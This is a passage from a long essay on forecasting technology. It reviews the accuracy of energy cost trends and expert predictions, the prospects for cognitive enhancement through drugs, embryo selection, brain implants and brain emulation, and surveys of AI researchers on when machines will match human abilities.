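Meng and colleagues compared experts with trends more directly in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They took experts' probability forecasts for six energy technologies, used Wright's and Moore's laws to make forecasts from the data available at the time, and checked both against 2019 costs. The trend forecasts' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, partly because the experts' ranges were generally narrower. The trend forecasts also had the more accurate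 median for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC.

However, the median cost forecasts from both methods were too high for five of the six technologies, so the trends, like the experts, were too pessimistic. The researchers warn against concluding that trends are usually more accurate than experts, because their longest horizon was ten years and all six technologies belonged to one industry that benefited from the same policies.

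For wind power, the cost trend was no better a guide than the experts. In *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 specialists in 2015 how much the cost of wind electricity would fall. The median answers were 24 to 30% by 2030 and 35 to 41% by 2050. By 2019, the cost of onshore wind had fallen by 28 to 36% from its 2014 level, and that of offshore wind by 28 to 49%. Costs had fallen as much in five years as the experts expected in about fifteen, and further than in the low-cost case, to which they gave only a 10% chance.

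The long-run learning rate for onshore wind was 10–20% per doubling, but it rose to 35–46% between 2014 and 2019. A forecaster who relied on the historical curve would therefore have missed by about as much as the median expert did. Some studies had shown offshore wind costs rising since 2000, so extrapolating from them would probably have given a further rise, whereas the experts at least predicted a fall.

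The most accurate experts in 2015 were more optimistic than the rest and also less certain, with a wider gap between their median and low-cost estimates. In a second survey in 2020, 140 specialists expected costs to fall by 37 to 49% by 2050. This was roughly the same percentage as before, but from a much lower starting point, so the new forecasts for 2050 were about half the old ones. The rapid fall of the previous five years soon proved an unreliable guide too, because rising interest rates and material costs led developers to cancel several large offshore projects in 2023.

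Social pressure may partly explain why people who know an industry well expect so little progress from it. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz in 2021 that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs in ten years. But social pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the solar specialists of 1973 publicly proposed a far steeper fall. They were planning a programme, while the later experts were estimating what would happen without any special effort. This difference may have led the two groups to err in different directions.

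It may be better to ask experts about something they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a design is and how much each buyer needs it customised. Researchers then use the records of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a learning rate. When they checked the method against solar and wind power, 83 to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. The method suits technologies too new to have a cost trend, but this was not a demanding test because solar and wind were already well known for their falling costs.

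### Winners, causes and the grid

The record of cost trends may look good only because researchers study technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. Their database already lacked technologies that failed too early for anyone to compile their costs. Way and colleagues accept that most technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation, and that solar, wind and batteries are among the exceptions.

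Their reply is that improvement rates within this group are very persistent, so a forecaster can wait until a trend is visible and then extend it. This would have worked for solar power, as it did for the computing forecasts that Albright checked. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,900 in 1956 and less than $150 by 1975, so a forecaster in 1973 had nearly two decades of falling prices to go on. But this approach can't be used for technologies that nobody has yet sold, such as fusion power, and long lists of predicted inventions consist mostly of such technologies.

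A second dispute is over whether more production causes lower costs. Under Wright's law, governments can make solar power cheaper by buying more of it. But lower prices also increase sales, so costs would fall as cumulative production rose even if the savings came entirely from laboratory research. Way and colleagues concede that production doesn't directly lower costs, but they use it because it is easy to measure and is correlated with things that do, such as research and effort. They also repeated their analysis with Moore's law, in which cost depends only on time, and reached similar conclusions.

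The direction of cause matters little for predicting the price while production keeps growing at its usual rate, but it is very important to a government deciding whether to spend money on speeding up that growth.

Forecasters also have to decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, shows that the same learning rate can give very different forecasts depending on how far one assumes lessons spread between regions and designs. Suppose world production doubles four times while one region's doubles once. At a learning rate of 20%, costs in that region fall by 59% if its manufacturers learn from everyone, but by only 20% if they learn from their own work alone.

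The most important objection for transforming the energy supply is that cheap modules do not guarantee cheap, reliable electricity. Solar plants produce nothing at night and little in a northern winter, so a grid that relies on them needs storage, more power lines or other plants in reserve. A cost per unit of solar electricity excludes most of these expenses.

Batteries are now cheap enough to store solar electricity from day to night. A battery pack that costs about $110 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, and is filled and emptied every day for ten years, stores each kilowatt-hour for about 3 cents, before interest, installation and losses. If the same battery stores summer electricity for the winter, it is used only ten times in ten years, and each kilowatt-hour costs $11 to store. No plausible learning rate would lower battery costs enough to close that gap soon.

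Way and colleagues estimate the cost of a whole energy system through 2070, including batteries for short-term storage and hydrogen-based fuels for long-term storage. They find a roughly 80% chance that moving quickly away from fossil fuels, by around 2050, would be cheaper than keeping them. The expected saving is about $12 trillion if future costs are discounted at 1.4% a year and $5 trillion at 5%.

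The result depends partly on limited data. Way and colleagues lacked a detailed cost history for power lines and assumed that their unit cost would never change. Electrolysers, which are needed for long-term storage, have a short and volatile cost record, and forecasts from past data were less accurate for them than for solar, wind and batteries. Even for solar electricity, the 95% range for cost in 2050 in the fast scenario is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. On the other hand, the researchers left out some cheap ways to balance a grid, such as paying customers to shift their use, because nobody had good enough data.

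### Prices and deployment by 2026

By 2025, Chinese factories were selling solar modules for roughly 10 cents per watt, or about 2 cents in 1975 dollars, one twenty-fifth of the goal set at Cherry Hill. Farmer and Lafond's 2013 forecast, extended to 2025, has a central value of about 34 cents in 2025 dollars. The Chinese price is around one and a half standard deviations below that, which is a large miss but not large enough to cast serious doubt on the model. Part of the gap may be temporary, because Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at a loss. American buyers also paid more than twice as much because of tariffs.

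The world had more than 2,000 gigawatts of solar capacity by the end of 2025. Solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2010. Battery packs cost about a tenth of what they did in 2010. *Clean technology cost projections*, a dataset published in October 2025, notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

The two kinds of trend diverge by the 2060s. If module costs keep falling by 10% a year, they will fall by 98% in forty years. On an experience curve, they fall only as fast as cumulative production doubles, and few doublings may remain. Five more would bring the total to about 64,000 gigawatts, enough to generate more than twice as much electricity as the world now uses. At a learning rate of 20%, five doublings cut the cost by 67%. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 18, although the formulas behind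 them were almost equally accurate in every test on past data. Way and colleagues mention some evidence that progress continues after a technology's growth levels off, which would favour the steeper decline.

The difference affects the price of electricity less than it seems. A large solar plant cost about 70 cents per watt to build in 2024, so modules at 10 cents per watt are only a seventh of the total. The rest goes on frames, wiring, labour and land, and these costs have generally fallen more slowly than module prices.

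## Brain augmentation: drugs, genetics, implants and emulation

Brain augmentation means raising mental ability above the normal range with drugs, genetics, implants or direct links to computers. Doctors usually aim for restoration, which means giving a patient an ability they have lost or never had. Both goals can involve the same drugs and devices, and forecasters often count progress towards restoration as progress towards augmentation.

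The success of restorative implants is a misleading guide to augmentation, as cochlear implants show. About a million people have had one, and many deaf recipients can follow a conversation with it. But the implant uses about 22 electrodes to do the work of some 30,000 nerve fibres, so a person with good hearing would hear worse with one. A restorative device only has to improve on the disability, while an augmenting device has to be better than a healthy brain with a phone and a keyboard.

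Vance's *The Merge* profiles the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, a paralysed man who can now move a cursor by thought. The introduction raises the question of whether he is a sign of a future in which humans and machines become one. In a paper for a US Air Force college, Cutter (2015) extrapolated from published laboratory results to enhanced military operators by 2040, and called the projection conservative.

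### The visions of 2002

The most ambitious official forecast of this kind is the US report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation. It came out of a conference that the foundation and the Department of Commerce held in 2001. The report argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science were merging. It listed twenty visions that could come true in ten to twenty years with the right decisions and investments, but gave no probabilities for them.

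Bainbridge later asked 26 contributors to the report and its sequels when they expected each vision to be substantially achieved. *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2006) gives the median answers. The table grades eight of the visions that concern human abilities, using the end of the original twenty years as the deadline.

| Vision | Contributors' median | By 2022 |
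|---|---|---|
| Instant access anywhere to information tailored to the user | 2015 | Yes, for anyone with a smartphone |
| Wearable sensors for health, pollutants and hazards | 2015 | Partly: watches track the heart but not chemicals |
| Cooperation across barriers of language and distance | 2020 | Largely |
| Faster, more reliable learning for people of all abilities | 2020 | No clear sign of it |
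| A body that is easier to repair and resists ageing | 2025 | No |
| Treatments that compensate for many disabilities and eradicate some | 2025 | Partly: compensation but no eradication |
| Fast, broadband brain–machine links that transform factories, driving and war | 2030 | No |
| Control of human, animal and plant genetics, with a wide ethical consensus | 2030 | Partly: the tools but not the consensus |

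Both clear successes came from phones and the internet, which left the body unchanged. Most of the other twelve visions are too vague to grade. One example is the prediction that new management principles will "vastly increase the effectiveness of administrators".

Within a few years of the report, its contributors thought the original schedule was too short, and their median estimates put nine of the twenty visions in 2025 or later. They had been invited to conferences on converging technologies, so they were probably more hopeful than most scientists. As with fusion, the editors could reply that the government never paid for the programme they had in mind, although it did spend heavily on brain research from 2013.

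The same survey covered another fifty applications, and its forecast dates for those involving the brain have not yet arrived. The contributors expected that by 2030 devices connected to the nervous system would significantly enhance cognition and drugs would cure mental illness with negligible side effects. They expected memory enhancement and a complete map of the human brain's connections in 2050. The latest date on the list was 2085, for machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. Progress has so far come in nearly the reverse order, since AI systems already do a great deal of intellectual work and no implant gives a healthy person any advantage.

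Wording affected these forecasts as much as it had the RAND panel's. The contributors gave 2030 for brain links that would "ensure military superiority" but 2045 for soldiers who control weapons by thought, which is much the same thing. They were too cautious about affordable sequencing of each person's genome, which they expected by 2035. Laboratories were offering it for around $1,000 by the mid-2010s.

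### Drugs

Methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine raise levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, signalling chemicals in the brain that affect attention and motivation. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, keeps people awake. All three can restore some of the performance people lose when they are tired, which is why armed forces have issued stimulants to pilots.

Stimulants improve the cognition of healthy, rested people only slightly. Roberts, Jones and colleagues pooled the placebo-controlled experiments in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020). Methylphenidate improved test scores by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with its largest effect on recall (0.43). Modafinil improved scores by 0.12 on average, and amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, the average gains from methylphenidate and modafinil would be about three points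 and two points, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 58th or the 55th for a few hours. The comparison with IQ is loose because the experiments tested particular skills.

Results on harder tasks are less encouraging. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. People tried harder on the drugs, spending more time and making more moves, but their choices were worse. Those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate. One plausible explanation is that many healthy brains already have close to the best level of dopamine for such work, so a drug pushes them past it.

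None of these drugs raises intelligence permanently, which is what the 1964 panel expected between 2000 and 2020.

### Choosing embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and usually transfer one embryo at a time. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of many thousands of gene variants to predict a trait such as IQ. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over a random choice is approximately

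gain in IQ points = 15 × √(R²/2) × E(n),

where R² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the predictor explains, and E(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos is likely to be above average. E(n) is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The division by two is there because embryos from the same parents have only about half of the population's genetic variation.

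| Share of variation explained | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (about the best published predictor of 2018) | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 33% | 3.4 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, used assumptions equivalent to the bottom row and calculated a gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten embryos. They concluded that selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, later estimated that the common variants these predictors use explain at least 33% of the variation in existing test scores, which limits the gain to about nine points.

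Companies now sell such predictions. According to a reader's comment in the online magazine Aporia, the calculator offered by one company, Herasight, shows a gain of about seven IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. For the formula to give that gain, the company's predictor would have to explain about 18% of the variation. The seven-point figure is the company's own, and it assumes that the chosen embryo implants. Many couples also have far fewer than ten usable embryos. Predictors work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study volunteers, and some of their accuracy comes from differences in upbringing between families, which can't help parents choose among their own embryos. Nobody has yet followed children selected in this way to adulthood.

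Much larger gains would require a further invention. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the process. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, puts the possible gain at several standard deviations in much less time than it takes a person to grow up. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have bred mice from such eggs and sperm, but no human has been born this way. The entry cites a median Metaculus forecast of 2033 for the first such human birth.

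Surveys found that only 13 to 28% of the public approved of screening embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval rose sharply afterwards.

Even quick acceptance of embryo selection would have little effect on the world by the 2060s, because children take so long to grow up. Someone born in 2035 will be 31 in 2066. If a tenth of all children born from now on gained five IQ points each, the average of their generation would rise by half a point. Iterated selection could change that figure, but only for people born after someone had shown that it worked and was safe.

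### Implants

A brain implant records electrical signals from neurons near its electrodes. For cursor control, surgeons usually place it in the area that controls movement. The user imagines moving a hand, and software learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements. For speech, the electrodes record from areas that control the mouth and throat. The software identifies likely sounds, and a language model turns them into words.

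| System | Electrodes | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, imagined handwriting (2021) | 192 | 18 |
| Stanford, attempted speech (2023) | 256 | 62, with about one word in four wrong |
| University of California, San Francisco, attempted speech (2023) | 253 | 78, with about one word in four wrong |
| University of California, Davis, attempted speech (2024) | 256 | 32, with one word in forty wrong |
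| Neuralink, imagined finger movements (2026) | 1,024 | 40 |
| Ordinary conversation | None | About 150 |

The Neuralink typing speed is the company's own figure, which Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported in January. According to the same report, able-bodied people control a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, and several Neuralink users have exceeded that range. The company aims for 140 words per minute in a speech trial.

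These speeds are a great improvement for people who can't move or speak, but they offer healthy people almost nothing, because 40 words per minute is ordinary typing speed. Even if Neuralink reaches 140 words per minute, its users will communicate slightly more slowly than people who talk to a computer.

An implant would have to do several things much better, including getting information into the brain, before a healthy person gained from it. The eye sends the brain an estimated 10 million bits per second, while experimental implants for blind people produce patterns of a few dozen dots of light. GESDA, a Swiss foundation that publishes expert forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, expects researchers to start sending sight and touch directly to the brain only at the 25-year horizon, and it gives no probability for this.

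An implant would also have to read thoughts that people can't already express quickly. Today's devices read intended movements, which are the last step before a person acts. They may save the time a finger takes to move, but they don't help anyone decide what to write. Nobody knows how to read an unspoken idea from a few thousand neurons, or whether that many is enough.

According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and can now record several thousand, roughly a tenfold increase in 17 years. At that pace, Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes would become about 230,000 in forty years, or one for every 370,000 neurons in the brain.

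The best evidence that an implant can improve thinking itself comes from research on memory. In 2018, American researchers studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, while the patients remembered pictures. They then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns, and recall improved by about 35%. But the group was small, and because epilepsy often damages memory, the experiment may have restored a lost ability rather than enhanced a healthy one.

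Safety is a further obstacle. In Neuralink's first recipient, most of the electrode threads slipped out of place within weeks, and software changes had to make up for the lost signals. Paralysed people may reasonably accept brain surgery for a device that works imperfectly, but few healthy people would accept that risk for one that lets them type no faster than they already do.

The number of recipients has grown more slowly than Neuralink planned. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics* compares the actual numbers with plans the company showed investors, as reported in 2023.

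| By the end of | Planned recipients, in total | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 | 3 |
| 2025 | 38 | 19 |
| 2026 | 117 | More than 30 by late November |
| 2027 | 616 | Not yet due |

Seven people received Neuralink's implant in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) describes Neuralink as the leader in funding and media attention but far behind firms that began implanting people earlier.

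In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that people with ALS, a disease that gradually causes paralysis, may be eligible. The company has not announced how many people will take part or when the trial will end. The implant does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

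Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors. It would need far more production capacity to change daily life. Musk has promised "high-volume" production. The head of a rival firm told The Debrief that this realistically means hundreds of implants a year, moving toward the low thousands. At 2,000 a year, forty years of production would supply 80,000 people.

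### Emulation: scanning, tracing and simulating

Whole-brain emulation would copy a brain into a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would reproduce the causal processes inside the brain, so it would either have the memory or lack it.

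The work has three stages:

- **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. A newer method swells the tissue up to about twenty times its size, so that cheaper light microscopes can see the connections.
- **Tracing.** Software follows each neuron from image to image to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. People then correct its mistakes.
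- **Simulation.** Programmers write equations for each neuron and adjust them until the model's activity matches recordings from living brains.

In their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if a detailed electrical model of each neuron was enough, and that emulation of small mammals should come one or two decades earlier. They expected it to take longer if the model also had to include the chemistry inside each cell.

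Their forecast for computers has already proved too optimistic. They expected that a $1 million machine could simulate a human brain using simple model neurons as early as 2019. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that even the simplest version would now take about 20,000 graphics processors, which would cost $500 million at roughly $25,000 each. The main limit is now moving data between the processors rather than calculation.

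Sandberg later estimated when brain emulation would arrive using a computer simulation. It repeatedly drew random values for the unknowns, such as how much detail an emulation needs and how quickly scanning and computing improve. The simulated dates clustered around the middle of the century or soon after, with a long tail of later ones. These dates depend on the guesses put into the model.

Scanning and tracing have made the most progress. In 2024, researchers completed the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A team at Berkeley used it to build a model that responded to simulated sugar much as a real fly's brain does and reproduced feeding and grooming. But the team had to silence most of the model's neurons, and the model could not fly, learn or court. For mice, which have 70 million neurons, researchers have scanned about a cubic millimetre of brain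 in detail, and the largest detailed models cover regions of around 50,000 neurons.

The number of neurons in a simulation is, by itself, weak evidence of progress toward brain emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120th of normal speed. The researchers had to guess the connections between neurons from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual neurons.

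The cost of reconstructing a neuron has halved roughly every five years, from about $16,500 for the first connectome, of a tiny worm, in 1986 to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. For a rodent's larger neurons, Schons estimates that correction alone costs about $1,000 each. Mapping a human brain for $30 billion would require a cost of 35 cents per neuron, which would take until the 2080s to reach at the same rate of decline. However, a new tracing program from Google reduces the correction people must do about 80-fold. If that whole saving carried over to human neurons, the cost would reach 35 cents around 2050 at that rate.

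A connectome is not enough to emulate a brain, because it doesn't show how strongly neurons respond or how they change with experience. No one has recorded every neuron's signals in any adult animal. Even in the worm, which has only about 300 neurons, researchers have recorded at most half of them, for a few minutes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, calls learning the hardest problem. Most brain models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they can't form memories. To find out how connections change over days, researchers would need to observe the same ones repeatedly, but the most detailed methods destroy the tissue.

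Schons expects a good emulation of a fly-sized brain in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse brain might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse brain could take ten years longer and the human brain 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay it to the late 2090s at the latest. He also expects the first human model to be generic, built from many people's data rather than copied from one person.

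### How confident specialists are

Other researchers also avoid precise dates. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human emulation a matter of "when, not if" and probably a few decades away. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that many neuroscientists think it is beyond current technology and computing power. Both can be true, since a technology that is impossible now could still arrive in 2060.

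In *What are memories made of*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 70.5% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and their strengths. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that a preserved brain could in theory be turned into an emulation. This is an estimate of whether the information survives, not of when anyone will be able to use it.

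The median also hides deep disagreement. *How likely is brain preservation to work* reports a median estimate of 41% on the related question of whether a well-preserved brain keeps its memories, but the answers peaked at about 10% and 75%, and relatively few respondents gave a figure near the median. The 1964 panel's answers about a brain link had a similar problem.

There seems to be no good survey on brain augmentation itself. Nobody appears to have asked a large group of pharmacologists for the probability of a drug by 2066 that lastingly raises a healthy adult's intelligence, or asked implant researchers when an implant will help a healthy person think or work better. The nearest substitute is the latest Japanese survey, whose median date for sharing sensations and states of mind is 2037, excluding respondents who doubted it would happen.

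## Surveys of AI researchers about human-level machines

Since 1972, AI researchers have answered surveys about when machines will match human abilities. Some of the dates they predicted in the early surveys have now passed.

### Polls from 1972 to 2023

The earliest known poll appeared in a 1973 article by Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near AI had estimated how long it would take to build a computer with "intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the results. Nobody chose 5 years, 1 person chose 10, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. (They print these figures as percentages, but the figures add up to 62 and are almost certainly numbers of people.)

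The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November of that year. It conversed fluently but often failed at simple arithmetic and reasoning, so few people would credit it with an adult's intelligence. The 18 respondents who expected success by 1992 were clearly wrong. How wrong the median was depends on what counts as adult intelligence. It was at most four years early if the AI systems of 2026 qualify, but machines have still not reached adult level if they must also be able to cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

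Michie's poll doesn't fit the usual story that early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) made this point when almost three quarters of the answers could still come true. But the poll is weak evidence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie's article says very little about the method, and it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself.

Forecasts were more pessimistic by 2006. At a Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people predicted when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years", fifty chose "never", and only nine expected it within 25 years.

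The main surveys used different definitions:

| Asked in | Who answered | Response rate | What the machine must do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Unknown | Show adult human intelligence | 2022 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 authors from two machine learning conferences | 21% | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | 2061 |
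| 2022 | 738 authors from the same conferences | 17% | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | 15% | The same | 2047 |

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey combined responses from four groups and found a median date of 2040 for human-level machines. Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), most of whom were committed to building it, also gave a median of 2040. Attendees of a philosophy conference, members of the Greek AI association and the most cited AI authors gave medians of 2048 to 2050. The AGI attendees made up 72 of the 170 respondents, which made the combined median earlier. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI researchers.

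Katja Grace led the last three surveys at AI Impacts, a research group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third. The definition in the table is for "high-level machine intelligence", which covers physical work as well as office work. Respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

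Most respondents didn't expect human-level machines to transform the world immediately. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty years. These answers stayed the same even though the expected arrival date of the machines moved by 14 years.

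### How thousands of answers become one date

In the 2023 survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve, to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for every year. They then averaged everyone's probabilities year by year. The average reached 50% in 2047, which need not have been any respondent's own answer.

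An average of this kind can hide a lot of disagreement. If three people's curves are at 5%, 50% and 95% in 2047, the average is 50%, the same as if all three had said 50%.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers and confirmed that opinion was this divided. When he pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He also took the median of the curves instead of the mean, which makes the most difference at distant dates. On the mean curve, the chance that every occupation will be automated reaches 80% only in 2843, because a minority who thought it would take centuries or never happen lower the average. Adamczewski's median curve, for tasks and occupations together, reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He has very little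 confidence that the median is the better choice.

The gamma curve is a smaller problem. It has only two parameters, so it often can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Such errors largely cancel out across the sample.

### Two ways to ask, two sets of dates

Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the years by which they would give an event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. They gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023:

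| | Asked for a year: even odds in | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

When researchers are asked for the probability that machines will be able to do a task by a given year, their answers imply a wait twice as long as when they are asked for the year directly. The combined forecasts for human-level machines show the same effect, with a wait of 34 years for the half of the sample asked for probabilities and 17 years for the half asked for years. The published date of 2047 combines both halves. Nobody knows which way of asking gives more accurate forecasts.

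The gap between the rows is larger and harder to explain. The combined date for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the one for tasks. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

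Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make full automation seem further away than the abstract phrase "every task". Some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

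Few respondents can have had a firm date in mind. Fewer than 8% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. Changing the question moved the date by 17 or 69 years, while seven years of AI progress between the first and third surveys moved it by 14. 2116 represents the opinion of AI researchers as fairly as 2047 does, but Adamczewski finds that people report 2047 far more often.

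*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap but mistakenly attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition to the earlier date. Their definition, doing most professions as well as a typical person, is a much easier standard than the one that belongs to that date, doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because the wording of the questions stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for automating all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The wider sample in 2023 doesn't explain the shift, since respondents from the original two conferences held much the same views as the rest. The most likely cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

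### Always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used 95 dated predictions published since 1950, reducing each to a single year. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

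They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory failed.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

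Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them. Researchers in artificial general intelligence put 54% of their dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists and 27% for other AI researchers. So predictions do cluster in that range, but mainly among the enthusiasts, and mainstream AI researchers did differ from outsiders. Each group contains few predictions, however. The database also consists mostly of predictions from people who chose to publish a date, and it seems to count Michie's whole poll as one prediction.

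Armstrong and Sotala also make a theoretical argument, independent of the spreadsheet, that people become good at judgements when they repeat them often and soon learn whether they were right. Nobody forecasting human-level AI gets that feedback. They distinguish "grind", which is work that more money and effort will reliably finish, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They say mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved.

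### The milestones scored

In 2023, AI researchers gave even odds that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2050. This was one of 39 narrower tasks in the survey, 32 of which dated from 2016. These tasks are a better test of the researchers' forecasts than human-level AI, because AI has now done many of them. The table shows some of the clearest cases.

| Milestone | Asked in | Even odds by | Result |
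|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | About on time: a program beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Late |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2016 | 2024 | On time or slightly early |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | 2024 | About three years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early |
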